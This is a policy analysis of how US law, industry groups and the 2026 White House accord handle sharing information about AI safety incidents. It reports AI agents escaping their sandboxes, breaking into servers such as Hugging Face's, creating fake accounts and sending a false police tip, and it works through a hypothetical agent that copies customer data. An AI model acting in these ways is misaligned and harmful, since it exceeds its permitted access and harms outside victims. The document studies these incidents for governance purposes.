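The volume of indicators depended on very few participants. One federal body that had shared about nine million stopped taking part in 2022. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024 and contributed more than eight million that year. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million. The total of about ten million is therefore a poor measure of how willing the average company is to share.

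The inspector general blames poor outreach for much of the decline in membership. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* describes the same complaint in the previous year's review. The service may also have been less useful than companies wanted. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* covers an earlier review, of 2019 and 2020, which found that the information was not always good enough to identify and stop threats. In the latest review, private participants told the inspector general that the service was useful. But only 10 of the 135 participants the office approached gave feedback, and those who did were probably among the more satisfied.

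These figures leave out most private sharing. A company that left the government's service may have kept sending warnings to its ISAC or to a commercial provider, and the 2015 law would have protected that sharing too. The decline may therefore reflect a poor service rather than less sharing overall.

The lapse removed the protection while the companies and the threats stayed much the same, so it should have been a better test. CISA officials expected "a likely reduction" in volume if the law expired, but that was a forecast. Even an accurate count from those six weeks would be hard to interpret, because the government was shut down for almost exactly the same period. A drop might have come from officials being absent rather than from companies' legal concerns.

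The campaign for renewal is evidence that companies value the protection. It is weaker evidence that they would stop sharing without it, since a company will also welcome protection for something it already does. The law probably makes cautious companies more willing to share, especially with the government, but they keep taking part only if they get useful warnings in return. SAFE will need to provide such warnings whether or not its members get legal protection.

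### The 2022 law on reporting by critical infrastructure

The 2015 law allows companies to share cyber threat information, while the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require some of them to report incidents and ransom payments. CIRCIA applies to organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and healthcare, and CISA must decide which organisations in those sectors are covered. They will have 72 hours to report a substantial incident after they reasonably believe it has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

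In return, the U.S. Code bars anyone from using a report, or obtaining it through discovery, in a court case or regulatory proceeding. The 2015 law has no such rule on evidence. The rule also covers drafts, emails and other records that exist only because the company was preparing the report. It does not cover records made for any other purpose, so a plaintiff can still demand the server logs on which the report was based.

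The law also bars lawsuits based solely on the submission of a required report, but a victim may still sue over the incident itself. Regulators may not bring enforcement actions using information they obtained solely through such a report, unless they have agreed to accept reports to CISA in place of the reports they require.

| | 2015 law | 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Voluntary | Mandatory for covered organisations once the rule takes effect; others may report voluntarily |
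| Typical information | Technical details of a threat | An account of an incident or ransom payment |
| Protection from lawsuits | Covers the act of sharing | Covers the act of submitting a required report |
| Use as evidence | No special protection | The report and its drafts are protected; the underlying records are not |
| Use by regulators | Barred for enforcement over lawful activities | Barred if the report is the only source, with an exception |
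| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Antitrust exemption | Yes | None stated |
| Position in late 2026 | In force until 11 December | Final rule pending on 10 November |

Companies that stay silent can lose some of this protection. If CISA suspects an unreported incident, it can first ask the company for information, and the company's answer has the same protection as a report. If the company doesn't answer adequately, CISA can issue a subpoena and pass what it obtains to prosecutors or regulators, who may use it against the company. This is close to the preferred arrangement in Kaplow and Shavell's model, because a company that cooperates is better off than one that has to be forced.

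The mandatory part is not yet in effect. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes public meetings in June at which the agency gathered more comments. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from lawyers at Wiley, notes that the text was not public and that companies could still ask for meetings about the rule's scope and burden.

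The rule was still under review on 10 November, when *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. Many comments on the proposal had asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork. The 2022 law thus provides a detailed model of legal protection for companies, but no evidence yet of how it changes their behaviour.

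### When the attacker is the company's own agent

Suppose an AI developer is testing an agent that should have no internet access, but a configuration error leaves a connection open. The agent finds a password on a public website, enters a delivery company's server and copies a table of customers. The developer discovers the intrusion in its logs and wants to share the logs with other developers through SAFE.

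Much of the material could qualify as threat information. The definition of a cybersecurity threat covers actions that may lead to "an unauthorized effort" to harm a system's security. It does not specify who must carry out the action, so an intrusion by a company's own AI agent seems to fit as well as one by a foreign hacker. A court might question whether software can make an "effort" or whether an accident counts as one. But the definitions are mostly technical, and even "malicious" command and control requires only unauthorized access or use.

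| Part of the logs | Would the 2015 law probably cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The commands the agent used to get in | Yes | They show how it defeated a security control |
| The exposed password and weak login system | Yes | They describe a security weakness, though a company should not circulate a working password |
| A description of the copied data | Yes, without the customers' names | It describes the harm from the incident |
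| The configuration error in the developer's test | Probably | The definition of a weakness includes processes and procedures |
| The agent's full reasoning and instructions | In part | Only what is necessary to describe the threat qualifies |
| Emails in which staff dismissed earlier warnings | Probably not | They concern the developer's conduct more than the threat |

The items near the bottom of the table are often the most useful for preventing repeat incidents. For example, other developers probably learned as much from OpenAI's account of its missed warnings as from a list of the commands its models had used. SAFE asks for both kinds of material, so a complete SAFE report would include a lot that the 2015 law might not protect.

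Other cases from 2026 fit the law less well. It excludes actions that violate only consumer terms of service, which may rule out some of the fake accounts that models set up on GitHub. It is also doubtful that the law covers the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the agent did not defeat any security control.

If the logs qualify as threat information, the 2015 law stops the delivery company from suing the developer for sharing them. But it does not stop a lawsuit over the break-in, which is the claim the developer most fears, or keep the logs out of discovery.

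The protection from regulators is also weak. It covers only lawful activities, and entering a stranger's server is hard to describe as lawful. If the developer sent the logs to the federal government, officials could use them only for purposes listed in the law, but one of those is prosecuting computer fraud. Prosecutors would usually have to prove intent, which might be difficult if the agent had escaped by accident, but the developer would have given them much of the evidence they needed to start a case.

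The 2022 law would help only a little more. The U.S. Code defines a reportable incident under this law as one "experienced by a covered entity", which points to the delivery company rather than the developer. The law also excludes events that nearly compromised a system, so it does not require companies to report near misses. The developer could probably report to CISA voluntarily, and the rule on evidence appears to cover voluntary reports too. A report sent only to SAFE would not get this protection, because the rule applies to reports submitted to CISA.

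With the invented figures used earlier, disclosure under the 2015 law would still pay only if the chance of exposure were above about 0.56. A law modelled on CIRCIA would lower that threshold to 0.44 at most, by removing the fines. Neither law was written for companies that report harm they have caused to someone else, and neither reduces the largest cost, private lawsuits.

The laws are more useful to the other participants in an exchange. Hugging Face could share details of the agents that attacked it with little legal risk, because it was the victim. Developers that received the details could use them to test their own systems without fear of an antitrust claim over the exchange. SAFE could therefore work reasonably well as a way for victims to warn others, even if developers remained reluctant to report on themselves.

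### The proposed AI information-sharing centre

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) under the Department of Homeland Security. It would share information about AI security threats with the industries that run critical infrastructure. The plan presented the center as a way to warn defenders and did not offer immunity to developers whose own models had caused an incident.

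It is unclear whether the centre has begun work. CISA, the part of the department that deals with industry on cybersecurity, had other demands on its staff in the autumn. In September, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that the agency was finishing the CIRCIA rule and setting up a new structure for coordinating with industry.

Such a centre does not have to be a government office. The law's definition of an information-sharing organisation includes "any formal or informal entity or collaboration" that gathers and distributes security information about critical infrastructure. An industry group could qualify, and perhaps SAFE could too if it handled that kind of information. Qualifying would add little legal protection by itself, because the 2015 law already protects indicators that one private company shares with another.

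The choice of recipient still matters legally. Sharing with a federal centre would preserve a developer's privileges, but prosecutors might see the material. By sharing with a private centre, the developer would avoid handing the material directly to prosecutors, but would be wise to send only the technical facts, without its lawyers' analysis.

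## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have stayed out of the Open Secure AI Alliance, but they belong to an older and much smaller body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members have a private agreement to share sensitive findings about their models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a second body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would write safety rules for the most capable models. SAFA is unrelated to SAFE, the alliance's draft incident exchange.

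### The Forum's members and entry terms

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. According to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023), they wanted to promote safety research and independent evaluations and to write best practices, and they called on other companies to join. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum still had only six members in June 2026.

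The capability requirement for membership is fairly loose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer can trail the leaders by several months and still qualify. SpaceXAI and several Chinese developers would probably meet this requirement, so it alone does not explain why the Forum has stayed so small.

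According to its *Membership* page, the Frontier Model Forum also requires a company to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. The company must show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release and that it supports outside evaluations. It must take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years. Members can disagree about policy, since Meta belongs even though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has publicly opposed new AI regulation.

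Members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board. The Forum does not lobby. Its executive director told a House subcommittee that it had allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and evaluations in nearly three years (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Even if the members provided all of it, that is roughly $600,000 a year per member, a small sum for companies of this size. The Forum also publishes technical reports and guidance and contributes to formal standards. It recommends practices to its members, but nothing public suggests that it checks whether they follow them.

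### What members share

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data;
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and details of who is behind them;
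- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

If Google finds a prompt that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, it can send the prompt to the other five members to try on their own models. They may use what they learn to build filters, design evaluations or train a model to refuse. The agreement allows nine such uses, all tied to safety or security, so a member may not use a competitor's finding to make its own product more capable. Companies outside the Forum see nothing unless the Forum later publishes guidance based on the finding.

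The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. The Forum says this led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether all six members contribute or whether two supply most of the material and the others mainly read it.

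Outsiders also cannot read the agreement. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that they therefore could not see how the Forum would enforce it, "if at all". In February the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May.

### Incidents and legal protection

The agreement does not require members to report incidents. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum treats incident reporting as a separate process of formally notifying a government authority after an event that meets set criteria. A member may still share the flaw that caused an incident or the capability it revealed.

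OpenAI's early warnings before the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified, because both autonomy and hacking ability are on the Forum's list. There is no public evidence that OpenAI told the other members about them. Both companies had been party to the agreement for 16 months when OpenAI made its public announcement in July, and Anthropic began searching its logs only after that. OpenAI may have shared something in confidence that Anthropic did not connect with its own tests. But all four developers whose models are known to have broken into real systems in 2026 were members, so the Forum was better placed than any other body to spread an early warning, and apparently it did not.

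Any protection comes mainly from the contract. The Forum worked with its members' lawyers to "establish necessary legal protections", and says its arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Like SAFE's promise of confidentiality, these terms do not bind victims or regulators. The 2015 cybersecurity law would cover some technical details of an attack, but not a finding that a model can help someone design a pathogen, because that is not a cyber threat indicator.

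Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when an agency might have to disclose information they volunteer. The Forum had been running its exchange for more than a year by then. If its director still found the law unclear, legal caution is probably one reason the exchange covers so little information and has so few participants.

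### From a public regulator to a private one

SAFA began as a proposal for something closer to a government regulator. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, traces the proposal to 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led standards body for frontier AI. He wanted to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms.

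Within five weeks Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan. All three wanted independent testing before release and a single body to set standards and certify compliance, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. They disagreed about how much power the government should have.

The White House considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order. The fullest account of what followed is 李's Chinese-language article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays reporting by The Information, an American technology news site. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed the idea, and the order stalled. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

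The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already in talks when Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to proceed without government oversight and launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. SAFA is not known to have launched by early December.

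### What SAFA would do

SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also set qualifications for independent auditors and define what companies must do to keep their earlier voluntary promises, such as those they made to the White House. The incident rules matter most here, because the three companies that have not joined the alliance behind SAFE would be writing competing rules. None of the published accounts specifies which events a member would have to report, how soon, to whom, or with what legal protection.

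The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. A privately funded tester could hire more people, but it would depend on funding from the companies whose models it tested.

The group has reportedly discussed several people for the top posts, including Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some of them had not yet been approached. A respected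 outsider at the top would help SAFA's reputation, but a chief executive has limited independence if the companies can remove them or cut the budget.

Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's enforcement powers are also undecided. The comparison with FINRA is weakest on enforcement, because American law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. A developer that disagreed with SAFA could leave and keep selling its models, unless customers or insurers required SAFA's certificate.

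Government oversight might also have protected the three companies from antitrust suits over writing rules together. Courts generally bar antitrust claims against conduct that the Commission supervises closely, because Congress has told the Commission to balance competition against investor protection. When the executive order stalled, the companies lost this possible protection as well as a way to make their rules compulsory.

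### Where the other companies stand

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Open Secure AI Alliance | Reported position on SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Founders | Not members | Planning it |
| Microsoft | Founder | Member | No reported role |
| Amazon | Joined in 2024 | Joined after the launch | No reported role |
| Meta | Joined in 2024 | Not a member | Outside the first round; Zuckerberg opposed the government version |
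| Nvidia | Not a member | Leads it | No reported role; Huang opposed the government version |
| SpaceXAI | Not a member | Member | No reported role, though Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's essay |

Meta's position is the least settled. The working group does not expect to assess Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, but SAFA would set the thresholds for assessment, and a sufficiently capable Meta model could cross them later. The group has not decided who may become a member, so three competitors could end up writing the rules that customers expect Meta to follow.

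A private SAFA removes Zuckerberg and Huang's objection to government involvement, but neither is known to have endorsed the new plan. Nvidia in particular has little reason to, since it has built its own alliance around open models and sells chips to many of the developers that might have trouble meeting SAFA's standards. Microsoft's absence is harder to explain, because it helped found the Forum and sells access to frontier models. It may have been left out to keep the talks small, or it may be waiting to see the terms.

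### Which agreements antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court first asks whether the companies made an agreement. OpenAI made no agreement when it halted training of a research model in July 2026. Even if two companies pause training in the same week, each may have reacted separately to the same news. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff needs facts that point to an actual agreement, and that parallel behaviour alone is not enough.

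If there was an agreement, the court looks at what kind. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are illegal almost automatically, and good intentions are no defence. Judges weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants can then show that it also helped competition, for example by making products easier to compare, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well.

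Safety standards normally get this more lenient treatment, but companies can abuse them. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the manufacturer behind much of the recruiting could be liable under antitrust law. The Court had also held an engineering society liable in 1982, after its volunteers used its name to suggest that a competitor's boiler part was unsafe.

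Congress has since reduced the risk for standards organisations. Under a 2004 law, courts must judge their standards work by the rule of reason, and an organisation that has notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission pays only the actual damages caused by an unlawful standard, rather than three times that amount.

This law might give SAFA little protection. It covers only organisations that are open, balance the interests involved, work by consensus and allow appeals. Three competitors meeting in private would struggle to show that they meet these conditions. The law also protects only the organisation, not the companies that take part. An older law gives similar protection to companies that do research together, which could include safety testing, but it does not cover a promise to hold back their own research.

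| What the companies do | Likely position under American antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One company pauses its own training | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Several share details of a dangerous flaw | Usually lawful; the 2015 law exempts much of it if the flaw concerns cybersecurity |
| They write a common safety test that anyone can use | Usually lawful |
| They promise not to release a model until it passes the test | Probably lawful if the test is fair and each company sets its own timetable |
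| They refuse to deal with companies that lack their certificate | Risky, especially if competitors cannot get one on fair terms |
| They agree to delay their next models by six months | Possibly illegal whatever the motive |
| They jointly ask Congress to require a delay | Lawful, because antitrust law does not restrict genuine petitions to the government |

### Why a joint slowdown is harder to defend

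Developers want an agreement because slowing down alone puts a developer at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, but if only one slows down, it gains 0 and its competitor gains 5. Each gains more by racing whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both therefore race and gain 1 each, when an agreement they could rely on would have given them 3 each. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, argued that developers must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.

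A customer may see the same agreement as a promise by competitors to withhold better products. The Justice Department accused American carmakers of this kind of agreement in 1969. They had been cooperating on pollution controls since the 1950s, supposedly to reduce smog, but the government alleged that they had agreed to delay the technology. The case ended in a settlement that barred them from agreeing to such delays.

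Carmakers were accused of delaying something that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying something they consider dangerous, but this difference might not be an adequate defence in court. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and a private group could not decide otherwise. A judge would give the same answer to an AI company that argued its market was too dangerous for normal competition. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, also warns that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic has raised as a possibility.

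Testing standards can slow development without setting a fixed pace. If a model fails SAFA's test, its developer has to spend time correcting it, but a faster or more careful competitor can still get ahead. Companies that want to reduce the pressure to race can do a good deal through such standards before they need permission to stop development.

### The subscribers' lawsuit and the proposed waiver

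On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). No court is known to have ruled on the claim.

The plaintiffs have some evidence. Altman and Musk quickly embraced Amodei's essay, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports. At a briefing three days before the lawsuit, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. But executives can publicly praise restraint without promising one another anything, and the reported talks concerned testing and audits rather than a joint delay and, as far as is known,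 did not involve SpaceXAI. The subscribers will also have to show that they lost something, such as money or access to a better model.

The suit was filed while the companies were still arguing about whether they needed legal protection. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Lehane agreed with Altman and cited the long history of safety cooperation among competing airlines. OpenAI's view is probably right for shared tests and warnings, but companies that agreed on the pace of development without a waiver would probably be taking a serious legal risk.

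Legal uncertainty does harm even if the companies would win in court. An analysis in Lawfare argues that developers' fear of antitrust scrutiny hinders genuine cooperation on safety. A lawyer who is unsure about a meeting will often advise a client not to attend, and people outside the company won't know what warnings it would have shared there.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies exchange information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data from their models. By mid-September it had become part of the annual defence bill, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Claims Journal. The exemption would help the Forum more than SAFA because it covers sharing information but not setting rules or slowing down.

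Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber, a business group, chose the experts, so their answers do not measure opinion in the profession. Guidance would tell companies what the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are likely to challenge, but it would not bind private plaintiffs, such as those who sued in September.

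### A small club or an open body

The case for a small club is based on knowledge and trust. The Forum's members have trained the most capable models and seen them fail in ways that other companies have not. They can discuss a working jailbreak or a biological hazard with five known partners, but sending it to an alliance of more than 120 organisations would amount to publishing it. The Forum also argues that a narrow scope puts the teams working on a problem in direct contact, without sending them too many reports they can't use.

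The knowledge argument is only partly convincing, because Hugging Face, the UK AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular all found or investigated incidents in 2026 without building a frontier model. As for trust, the members could have warned one another about escaping agents before July, but there is no sign that they did.

The main objection is that a small group of companies will write rules that suit themselves. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic's safety proposals to a plan by drug companies to design an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs. The danger is real for developers of open models, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both warned policymakers about such models and would help decide what counts as safe. 李 reports similar worries within the industry. SAFA's first round would mostly bind the companies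 that wrote the rules, which is some evidence against a self-serving motive. But the thresholds could later cover competitors who had no say in setting them.

Members can also make rules too weak, which harms the public more than it harms competitors. The Forum wants the companies that will have to report incidents to help define what counts as one. Their engineers know which definitions are workable, but the companies also have an interest in narrow ones. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating new institutions without solving the underlying problem.

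Giving the two jobs to different bodies would avoid much of this conflict. A small group is suited to exchanging jailbreaks and other dangerous details, and the Forum already exists for that. Standards and incident definitions contain few secrets, so SAFA could publish its drafts, give votes to customers, independent researchers and developers of open models, and let companies appeal against its decisions. These changes would slow SAFA down and take some control from its founders. But they would also make it harder to accuse SAFA of shutting out competitors, and give it a better chance of qualifying for the 2004 law's protection.

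## White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page safety pledge at the White House. (xAI is part of SpaceX, so some accounts list SpaceX or SpaceXAI instead.) Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the Open Secure AI Alliance includes all six companies. The pledge probably attracted all of them because it requires less than membership in either group. Signatories do not have to report anything to their competitors and face no penalty for ignoring the terms. Pledges made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 give some idea of what to expect from this one.

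### The four points

The pledge has two names. President Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI. The document's own title, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It begins from the principle that each company is responsible for the safety of its own technology. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up:

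- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from these teams and auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

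The first point covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and its wording on hacking is clearly a response to the break-ins of the summer. But none of the four points requires a company to report an incident to anyone outside the company, and reports go only as far as the board. If a signatory's model broke into a hospital's records, the company would have failed to meet the first point, but the accord would not require it to tell the hospital, the government or other developers.

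American companies have a similar structure for their accounts. Since 2002, federal law has required listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors, and their executives must vouch for the internal controls on financial reporting. Outside auditors examine the accounts, a public board inspects the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false reports can go to prison. The accord has a similar committee and auditor, but no body that inspects the auditors and no penalties.

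It offers no legal protection either. An auditor's report could become evidence in a victim's lawsuit, as could the logs that SAFE would have its members keep. For example, the victim could cite an auditor's warning about an open internet connection through which a model later escaped.

Shareholders might also sue. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors can be liable if they make no effort to monitor a central risk or ignore clear warnings about it. In 2019 the state's supreme court allowed a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A safety committee would help an AI company's directors defend against such a claim, but its files would also contain any warnings they had ignored.

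The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which raises the same antitrust questions as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The president's support does not exempt them from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that informal approval from government officials did not excuse oil companies for fixing prices. Common safety standards are much easier to defend than fixed prices, but four of the six signatories were already facing the chatbot subscribers' lawsuit when they signed.

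### Who did not sign

Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the 2023 pledge, are the most notable companies that did not sign the accord. Neither is known to have explained why. They are also the only two members of the Frontier Model Forum that have joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, so they are unlikely to object to cooperation in general. The White House may not have invited them, or it may have wanted only companies it regards as leaders. No European or Chinese developer signed, so the accord does not cover Mistral or Z.ai, whose models American companies can download and run.

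### The first deadlines

In September the accord had no deadlines. In early October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted its charter later that month (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December its members met the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The last column of the table covers how an outsider could tell whether a company had met each deadline.

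| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only what the company announces |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
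| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a compliance review by a board committee of independent directors | Only what the company announces, because board minutes are normally private |

The dates make the pledge more useful, since a journalist can ask each company in January whether it has hired an auditor. But Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The board review is weaker still, because the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

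The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. They could use an existing framework. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions one that the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with advice from several AI companies. Otherwise, an auditor may have to judge a company by the company's own rules while depending on it for payment.

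External scrutiny could still be the most valuable part of the accord, because a company that expects an auditor to read its logs has a reason to read them first. Anthropic found its fourth break-in, from January, only because its staff were collecting records for METR.

The accord's effect will be hard to measure. Deutscher notes that the signatories had already adopted several of its practices, so some of them can meet the deadlines by renaming existing teams. Anthropic disclosed more incidents on 9 October, ten days after signing, but it had been publishing such reports since July, and the accord did not require the October disclosure.

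### Arguments for and against the accord

Supporters think a voluntary pledge can keep up with technology better than a statute. Companies can revise a one-page pledge at their next meeting, whereas Congress may take years to amend a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the House AI task force's earlier recommendations obsolete (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

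*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Two signatories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, were more restrained and called the accord a start, though they presumably want different things to follow it. Amodei is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing development, and Zuckerberg has opposed new regulation. The text is compatible with both positions because it allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

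In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

Critics object that the accord carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. In his view, the accord does not change companies' incentives, because a developer that spends an extra month on controls still loses a month to its competitors.

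An example appeared on the day of the signing, in a New York Times report that Basu relays. According to the report, OpenAI's staff had raised safety concerns months before its models broke into other organisations' systems, and executives had dismissed the concerns. OpenAI therefore already had staff who saw the danger, as the accord's second point envisages, but they lacked the power to stop the work. A board committee that heard from those staff directly might have acted, or it might have accepted the executives' judgement, in which case nobody outside would have known.

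### Who could enforce a promise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the most plausible enforcer. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had misled users about who could see their information, and in 2019 it paid a $5 billion penalty for violating the settlement. If an AI company advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the FTC could probably bring a similar case. A promise to have "robust internal controls" would be much harder to enforce, because the company could argue that whatever controls it had were robust.

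Asked about AI used for harm, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and Duball notes that he left out the FTC. However, Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting.

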